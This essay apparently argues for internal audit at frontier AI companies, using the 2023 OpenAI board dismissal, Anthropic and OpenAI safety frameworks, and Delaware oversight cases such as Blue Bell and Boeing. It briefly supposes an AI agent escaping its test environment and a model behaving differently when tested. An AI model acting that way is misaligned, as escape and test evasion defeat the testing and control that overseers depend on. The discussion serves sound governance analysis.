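# Internal audit as an independent check on what AI company boards are told

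## Why do directors depend on what management tells them?

Internal audit is a function within a company that examines its risk management, controls and governance, and reports to the board independently of the executives whose work it examines. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. AI companies have been slower to adopt it, although their boards now share in decisions about models that could do serious harm. The case for internal audit is that directors answer for a company's risks but learn about them mainly from the people they supervise.

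A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing the company, and it can appoint and remove the chief executive. Management means the chief executive and the other executives, who run the company and report to the board. In some countries the chief executive may also sit on the board or chair it. Most boards also have non-executive directors, who are not part of management and usually serve part-time. They may have full-time jobs elsewhere, and they see the company through scheduled meetings and the papers sent beforehand.

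Board papers come from management. Jonas Schuett (2024) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that part-time directors rely on what executives give them, and that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear instead of what it needs to hear. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which writes the profession's standards, called the chief executive the typical "focal point" for communication between management and the board in its position paper on governance roles (IIA, 2020). So the chief executive, whose performance the directors judge, has a large say in what they see. Other managers also speak to boards, and directors can always ask for more information, but they have to know roughly what is missing to ask for it.

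Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who comes to know more about how it is going and has somewhat different aims. Here the board is the principal, because the law makes it responsible for overseeing risk, and the executives who handle the risks are the agents. The knowledge gap and the difference in aims would each do little damage alone. If executives shared all the directors' aims, they would pass on whatever mattered, and if directors could see everything for themselves, they could step in whenever executives' aims differed from theirs.

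Executives' pay and standing depend on how the company seems to be doing, and reporting a serious problem may mean delaying a product to fix it, so even honest executives have reasons to present things well. Much of the softening can happen before an account reaches them. Schuett points out that the people who build an AI model often run the tests on it too, and that they may play down a worrying result without realizing it. Their manager condenses what they write, and the manager's manager condenses it again. An executive can then, in good faith, give the board an account that omits bad news left out two levels below. The board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, is of little use against this because directors need good information to know when to use it.

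### Four ways a report can mislead

A board report is any account of risk that management gives the directors, whether a long document or a remark in a meeting. It can mislead in four ways. Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

The crudest way to mislead a board is to make a false statement. For example, a head of security might write that her team has tested the controls protecting the model's weights when it never ran the test. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

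An omission is harder for directors to spot than a false statement. For example, management could send the board correct results from forty tests for dangerous capabilities but leave out that outside specialists got past the model's safeguards the week before.

A summary can also be accurate and still mislead directors. A board might hear that a model passed 38 of 40 safety tests, which sounds reassuring, but not that the company's own rules treat either of the two failures as a reason to stop the release. The full results may even be in an appendix that no director had time to read.

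An otherwise sound report can reach directors too late to inform their decision. For example, they might approve a larger training run on the tenth of the month and only on the twenty-fourth receive a full and careful account of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment during the previous run.

A report is accurate if its statements are true, and complete if it includes everything the directors need to judge the risk. Of the four problems, only the false statement is strictly a failure of accuracy. The forty test results were accurate but incomplete, and the account of the escaped agent was accurate and complete but late. Checking each sentence of a report against the facts will therefore reliably catch only the false statement. To catch the other problems, an auditor has to start somewhere else, such as the company's incident records, and ask which incidents should have reached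 the board and when.

Whether a report is complete is also more a matter of judgement than whether it is accurate. Part-time directors need short reports, which leave things out. A board that received every test log would be no better informed than one that received a single slide. The people who choose what to include usually have a stake in how the results look.

### Internal audit and the three lines model

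The IIA defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that evaluates and improves governance, risk management and control. Assurance here means an independent, evidence-based statement on whether something is as management says it is. The auditor reaches it by comparing what she finds with an established criterion, such as a law or the company's own policy. The chief audit executive, who heads the function, usually reports to an audit committee, a group of directors to whom the board has delegated this part of its work.

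People who write about AI often use "internal audit" loosely to mean any audit by someone inside the organisation, such as a team of engineers checking a colleague's model for bias. Schuett explains that the corporate function is different: it examines the company's risk management practices, exists to give the board assurance, and sits outside senior management's control. The engineers may do excellent work without any of this, and if their manager dislikes the result, nothing entitles them to take it to the directors.

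Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is a borderline case of internal audit. Its adversarial work resembles an auditor's, because its mandate is to demonstrate how the company's methods for keeping models under control could fail. Schuett mentions the team as a model for some of the technical testing that internal auditors might do. But in the public information he had in 2024, he found no sign that any frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) had an internal audit function in the corporate sense.

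The three lines model, which most listed companies have adopted, divides risk work into three roles, one of which is internal audit. The first line is the people who deliver the company's products or services and are responsible for managing the risks of doing so. At an AI company this would include the researchers who train a model and the staff who put it on the market. The second line is specialists, such as security and compliance staff, who support, monitor and challenge the first line's management of risk. Internal audit is the third line. It runs no operations and makes no decisions about risk, so it is free to examine how the first two lines do this work.

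The second line exists to challenge the first, but a board also needs a third because, according to the IIA, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Some companies let the chief risk officer, the most senior executive responsible for risk management, report directly to the board, and certain regulators insist on it. Even so, second-line staff advise on management's decisions and help to shape them. A risk officer who helped to design the tests for a new model is poorly placed to tell the board that they were badly designed.

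Internal audit gets its independence from specific powers that the board holds or grants. In the IIA's account, the board appoints and dismisses the chief audit executive, approves her work plan and budget, and meets her without management present. Auditors have free access to the people and data they need. They also decline to give assurance on anything they have recently been responsible for. If a chief audit executive takes on some of the company's legal compliance, for example, a qualified outsider has to provide assurance on that area instead. One small gap is that the chief audit executive may report to a senior manager for administrative purposes, and a manager with a say over her working conditions may have some influence over her work as well.

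The Three Lines Model has critics, and the IIA has revised it more than once. The IIA issued its latest statement on the model in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the three roles did not change. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the new statement is written primarily for the board. The same page states that not every organisation is required to have internal audit.

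### A report on the risk and a report on the report

Schuett bases the argument for internal audit at AI companies on the difference between what two executives tell the board. The chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is and what the company has done about it, while the chief audit executive tells them how far they can trust that account. In Schuett's example, the audit executive might tell the board that management's method for evaluating risks is flawed.

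The chief audit executive can tell directors about the evidence behind a risk rating, even though she might have no view on whether the rating is right. Suppose the risk officer reports a low risk that criminals could use a new model to break into computer systems. The audit executive can establish that the testers used an earlier version of the model, or that the team that built the model also graded the answers. A director who hears both reports learns that the "low" rating may be correct but that the evidence for it is weak.

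Some invented numbers show what this is worth. Suppose that directors begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate, and management then reports that the safeguards are adequate. Suppose also that management would give this report 95% of the time if it were true and, because of the pressure to release, 60% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the remaining chance of inadequate safeguards at

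(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

The report should barely have changed the directors' views. At a second company, where management would call bad safeguards adequate only 10% of the time, the same report would lower the chance that the safeguards are bad to below 3%. Because the wording is the same at both companies, a director can't tell from it which kind she oversees. An auditor who has studied how the company reaches such conclusions can give her at least a rough idea.

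One objection is that internal audit only shifts the problem, because the chief audit executive is another agent who knows things the board does not. Her incentives differ from management's, since she has no release date to meet and the board decides whether she keeps her job, but Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. He also thinks that few people yet combine expertise in auditing with expertise in AI, and he wants outside auditors as a complement. Internal audit would not guarantee that the board learns the truth, but it would give directors a second source of information, with less reason than management to make management look good.

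### Decisions that AI company boards cannot check themselves

All of this would apply equally to a bank, but AI companies have also published safety frameworks. These rules set out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides, and they give directors a part in particular technical decisions.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a model, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated that this committee can delay a major release over safety concerns, and according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair has testified that it has done so. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the directors' approval in one situation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if the company justifies going ahead partly by marginal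 risk (roughly, the risk that its own model adds to what other developers' models already pose), its risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors.

A director would struggle to check management's report herself. The company's staff choose which dangerous capabilities to test for. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves once the public has it, and Schuett worries that a sufficiently capable model might behave differently when tested. Directors also have little time to check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days.

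Appointing directors who understand the technology partly reduces this dependence. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has appointed to its board Paul Christiano, who once led the company's research on aligning AI systems with human interests. A director with his background will spot a weak argument faster than most. But he still reads a selection that other people made, and his expertise is more useful for finding flaws in a summary than for noticing that a test result was left out.

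Managers also have unusually strong incentives to reassure the board. The frameworks that Schuett examined committed companies to pause development or deployment if their safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate, and they may follow the framework's procedures while ignoring its purpose. Outside testers do not solve this problem because they mostly examine models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that anybody was providing assurance on whether companies complied with their own frameworks. Schuett describes how a board could believe that the company's framework is effective without knowing that the company never put parts of it into practice.

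Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary example of how much gaps in directors' knowledge can matter. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett writes that too few details were public to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

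## What did OpenAI's directors say they were not told?

Much more about the dismissal has come out since Schuett wrote. Two of the directors who voted for it have explained their decision in interviews and under oath. The journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao each published a book on OpenAI in 2025. When a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury heard evidence from most of the people involved in the dismissal. The directors' complaints concern a product launch, an investment fund, several safety reviews and remarks about one director's academic paper.

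The evidence for these complaints is uneven. A few points are documented, meaning that a public record or the company concerned confirms them. Others rest on sworn testimony. The rest are reported, either in interviews or by journalists whose sources were often anonymous. Altman disputes the general charge of dishonesty, and he or OpenAI has also answered some of the specific points.

### The board of 2023

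OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors governed both and owed their duty to its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits humanity. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 without a seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority could remove another director or the chief executive.

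Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were non-executives. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Removing the chief executive took four votes, so the non-executives needed at least one executive to join them.

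In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so removing Altman did not seem feasible until several directors left in quick succession.

Toner has described Altman as the non-executives' main source of information. McCauley told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, because its founders had designed it to resist pressure from investors. But the structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted in its report of her evidence. McCauley testified that by late 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

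### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The board voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence. The directors announced the dismissal on 17 November. Their public statement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

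The directors met opposition almost at once. McCauley testified that they heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He also testified that over the weekend she told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, a rival, whose leaders would take charge. He did not know which side had raised it, and he opposed it. The talks ended quickly.

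On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday 20 November employees began signing a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Over 750 people eventually signed, according to the summary of the trial evidence. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, though not at first as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

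Sutskever had signed the employees' letter himself, and he told the court that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the board's decision. But Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

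The employees' letter, which OpenAI's defenders often cite as a verdict on the dismissal, is poor evidence about whether Altman had been candid. The employees had not seen the board's evidence, many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, and by the Monday they were choosing between Altman's return and the company's probable collapse. The letter does show how badly the directors had misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

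### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that nobody had told the board in advance and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, testified at the trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had given a similar account two years earlier.

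According to this testimony, the board heard nothing beforehand, and the main disagreement is over how much that mattered. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that people inside OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been on the market for more than eight months. If nobody expected the product to be important, failing to mention it looks like carelessness. The omission would be more serious if the directors had asked about forthcoming products and still heard nothing, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether they asked.

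Toner said that Altman never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Regulatory filings named Altman as the fund's owner until the spring of 2024, when OpenAI transferred control to someone else. Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that a director first heard something was odd about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, when another guest was discussing who would receive its profits.

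OpenAI has answered that the arrangement was temporary, that it was quicker to set the fund up in Altman's name, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. Even if that is true, the directors had reason to want to know about the fund, because whoever controls a fund can influence which companies it backs, and they were relying on Altman having no competing interests. Toner complains that Altman withheld information about both ChatGPT and the fund, which is a weaker charge than lying, but her complaints about safety go further.

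### What the board heard about GPT-4's safety reviews

Toner said on the podcast that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could hardly know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. She gave no details at the time, but two episodes in Hagey's reporting fit her description.

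Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed certain model releases for safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Hagey's book, reports that in the winter of 2022, before GPT-4 was released, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. In Hagey's account, Toner asked for proof and found that only one had been approved.

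If the story is right, OpenAI's chief executive told the board something false about safety, and a director caught it by asking for the record. This is the most serious of the allegations about safety, and in principle the easiest to settle, because the approvals would be on file at one or both companies. So far the only evidence is reporting based on insiders' accounts. Even if the figure was wrong, Altman may not have lied. He may have believed that all three approvals had gone through, or someone on his staff may have told him so. Toner's word on the podcast was "inaccurate", which could describe a lie or a mistake, although she also accused him of "outright lying" in some cases that she did not identify.

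In the second episode, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it, and nobody told OpenAI's directors. According to Hagey, they found out only because an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises her reporting, lists the failure to disclose the test among the directors' grievances against Altman.

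Microsoft first denied that its Indian tests had used OpenAI's new model, but in June 2024 it told The New York Times that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, without prior review by the safety board. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, also discusses a confirmation of the story. The claims that management did not inform the directors, and that one of them found out by chance, are reported but not documented. How far the omission counts against Altman depends on when he learned of the tests, which Microsoft ran. The published accounts leave the timing unclear.

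### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before it dismissed Altman. The dispute is about whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review the model and what Altman told Murati about this.

Hao writes that Altman told Murati he thought OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw the legal team, and he had no idea how Altman had got that impression. Sutskever included the episode in his memo to the board, under a heading about "lying to Mira" over Kwon's opinion.

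In a recorded deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had told the truth in his statement about the legal department. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no". The lawyer also asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023. After a long pause, she said, "not always".

So there is testimony that Altman misinformed Murati, but what happened to the model is much less certain. One of OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had thought at the time that he knew, but his knowledge was second-hand, and he had never spoken to Kwon.

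Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put a stronger version to the jury while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofits who was paid by Musk's side. Molo said that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming those facts to be true, so his answer is not evidence that the release happened that way.

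Altman's alleged falsehood was to Murati, an executive, and not to the directors, who heard about it from her and Sutskever. But if Murati had believed Altman, she might have told the board in good faith that the lawyers saw no need for a review.

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies can signal their intentions about AI. Part of it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back a chatbot. Altman objected to the paper. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that he had at one point supported her leaving.

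Toner said on the podcast that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go, and that McCauley had said nothing of the kind. A person familiar with Altman's views told The New Yorker in late 2023 that Altman accepted he had handled the attempt to remove Toner clumsily, but that he had not tried to manipulate the board.

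Toner also said the paper's importance has been greatly exaggerated. She said the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman by late October, and the episode damaged what trust they had left. This allegation differs from the others because the alleged falsehood was about a director's opinion, so McCauley could check it against her own memory and the directors could compare notes without anyone else's records.

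### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He testified that one of the non-executive directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots after they had discussed the matter. He sent the memo only to the three non-executive directors, by self-deleting email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

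Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes Sutskever collecting evidence for a year. In his deposition, he gave a slightly different account, saying that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and that he put the memo together at the directors' request.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever accepted that he had not checked several of the claims he took from her. For instance, he wrote that the start-up investment firm Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since denied that the firm fired Altman. Graham says the firm asked Altman to choose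 between running it and running OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI.

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular colleagues. He did not know whether they had, and did not recall discussing it with them. It had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo himself, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. Asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge, he said that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". He said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

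The directors had a reason not to ask around. Toner said that they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he learned of their plans, so they told almost nobody outside their legal team. The secrecy kept Altman from finding out about their discussions, but it also kept the directors from checking their evidence with the people who could have corrected it.

Much of the memo goes back to Murati, so her evidence to the court, Sutskever's and the directors' views of Altman's management partly overlap and should not be counted as separate confirmations. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati described her criticism as entirely about management, which is narrower than the directors' case. The directors or their contacts learned of the ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund, the three GPT-4 enhancements and the Indian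 test independently of the memo, which makes the pattern more convincing than the memo alone would.

### Altman's answer, and the trial

In May 2024 Altman said publicly that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events. Two years later he was asked under oath about the witnesses who had called him dishonest. He said he did not agree with them and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

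The witnesses against Altman described a general pattern as well as particular incidents. In her recorded testimony, Toner said the directors dismissed him for a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. McCauley spoke of repeated crises and of senior staff who had begun to copy his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she thought his deceptions had fostered a culture of lying. Toner has acknowledged that this kind of case is weak because Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. A pattern can still be real, but outsiders can assess it only through the incidents they know about, and Toner has said she cannot share all of them.

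Nearly everyone who testified had something at stake. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies. But Sutskever also had reasons to favor OpenAI. He still had a financial stake in it, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the affair and had reason to defend their decision to fire Altman. Altman had his own position to defend.

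The silence of other former employees is weak evidence either way. Fortune (2024) quoted Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who had signed a promise not to criticise the company because he would otherwise have lost shares he had already earned. Altman said he had not known that OpenAI's exit documents threatened people's shares, and that the provision should never have been in them.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026. The suit claimed that OpenAI had wrongly abandoned its charitable purpose. The verdict was not a finding that Altman had been candid with his directors in 2022 and 2023, because Musk's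 case did not depend on that.

### The WilmerHale review

The directors who left in November 2023 had asked for an independent investigation. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the new board, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events behind the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and members of the previous board. Sutskever has confirmed that the investigators interviewed him.

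WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down. It found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer.

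The review's conclusion went against a common belief about the affair. Fortune (2025) still wrote that the dismissal had at first been attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". The conclusion can be reconciled with Toner's account. She claims that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, but she has not claimed that they removed him because they judged a product to be unsafe. A board can lose trust in its chief executive over what he tells it about safety, whether or not any model is dangerous.

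Taylor has relied on the review to answer the former directors. After Toner's podcast interview, he said the company was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He repeated WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not behind the decision, and pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In The Economist, he and Summers rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. This is evidence of how Altman treated the new board, but it is weaker evidence of how he treated the old one, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over candour has good reason to be careful with the old directors' successors.

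OpenAI has never published a full report of the investigation. *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, an anonymous online summary of the reporting on Altman, claims that WilmerHale never produced a written report and only briefed directors orally, and that the company had chosen those directors after consulting Altman. Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. OpenAI's published summary of the investigation contains no finding on any individual allegation, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether WilmerHale checked how many of the three GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved.

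## What does the law expect of directors who rely on management's reports?

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. According to the State of Delaware, directors owe the corporation duties of care and loyalty. Care roughly means becoming informed before deciding, and loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's benefit. A company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Anyone who sues directors for missing something therefore usually has to show that they acted in bad faith.

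### Relying on officers in good faith

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute (*§ 141. Board of directors*), a director who was misinformed is "fully protected" if she relied in good faith on the company's records, or on reports and statements from its officers, employees or board committees. She may also rely on outside experts if she reasonably believes that the matter is within their competence and the company chose them with reasonable care. The text does not attach these two conditions to what officers tell her.

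The rule exists because directors can't be expected to verify every detail, as H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of an online law casebook, explains. It adds that their reliance must be reasonable and in good faith. If a head of security falsely claims to have tested the controls, directors who approve a release because they believe the claim should be protected, but a director who knew the test never took place would not be.

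The harder cases are in between. A board that already doubts its chief executive's word, as McCauley said OpenAI's did by late 2023, would have more trouble claiming that it relied on him in good faith. Atkins (2014), in *Reliance by Directors*, argued that the section, as then applied, did not protect directors enough. Even so, the section does not require a director to have anyone check a report before relying on it.

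### The duty to have a reporting system

Section 141(e) covers the information directors receive, but a separate line of cases addresses problems that never reach them. The first was *Caremark* (1996), a suit over a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which concerned a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions.

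Directors can breach this duty in two ways. They may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", in the words of *Stone*. Or they may have set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the most recent major ruling on the subject, that a plaintiff must show the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The directors in *Stone* won, although the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and no red flags had reached them.

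Most of these suits are derivative, meaning that stockholders sue on the company's behalf. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, so the stockholders must first explain why these directors could not decide impartially. They usually argue that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The judge rules on this before trial, assuming that the specific facts in the complaint are true. If the stockholders win at this stage, the case can continue, but they have not yet proved that the directors did anything wrong.

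### Listeria at Blue Bell

The best-known case about an uninformed board is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. Three people died, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell was privately held, so directors' duty of oversight does not depend on a stock-market listing.

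Managers had received test reports showing listeria in certain plants. The directors heard some favourable news about food safety, but their meeting minutes recorded no discussion of the bad results. The law firm Skadden (2019) quotes the court's summary that "this information never made its way to the board". This was an omission, and everything the directors did hear may have been true.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because it thought the complaint raised doubts about how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, but not about whether there was one. The Supreme Court reversed. According to JD Supra, the directors had set up no committee on food safety, no regular process for management to keep them informed, and no schedule for discussing the subject. The court considered food safety too central to a company that only makes ice cream for the board to leave it unmonitored.

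The defendants in the Blue Bell case pointed to government rules and regular inspections. The court answered that nominal compliance with regulations did not mean the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. An AI company's board could expect the same answer if it pointed to outside testers who report to management. But the court only let the claim go forward. It did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith, or say that anyone had to audit the reports a proper system would have produced.

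### Two cases about Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Stockholders accused Boeing's directors of much the same failure as Blue Bell's. Their complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. It also alleged that management reported on safety irregularly and passed on mostly favourable or strategic information, while internal warnings did not reach the board. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe.

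In September 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed on both grounds, the missing system and the ignored red flag, but dismissed the claim against the officers. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification* that the court had only a "partial record". The parties settled that November, so no court tested the allegations on a full record. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million, created a board committee on aerospace safety, gave management detailed reporting duties, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

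On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the case.

This time, management discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The stockholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on the reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn concluded that many of them described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, that others had no clear connection to the accident, and that some contained too little information to put the directors on notice.

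Boeing's workers made no record of opening the door plug, although aviation rules required records when they removed parts. The directors learned from yearly compliance reports that the regulator had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. In court, the stockholders could not show that the directors knew what these letters and notices were about, so the reports did not count as a red flag about missing records. The vagueness of the reports helped the directors, though an auditor might well have criticised it.

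The other topic was employees wrongly certifying that they had completed a manufacturing step. The directors heard that the problem had held steady from 2021 to 2023 and that management's remedies had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn found no red flag here either, because management was visibly working on the problem. This limit on lawsuits is sensible, since judges are badly placed to second-guess management's remedies. It also means that directors can satisfy the law by following management's reports on its own remedies, even when those reports show little progress.

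The two Boeing cases differ mainly in whether the board had channels for receiving safety information. A new committee and ongoing reports did not prevent the second accident, but they made it very hard to accuse the directors of bad faith.

### Must officers report problems upward?

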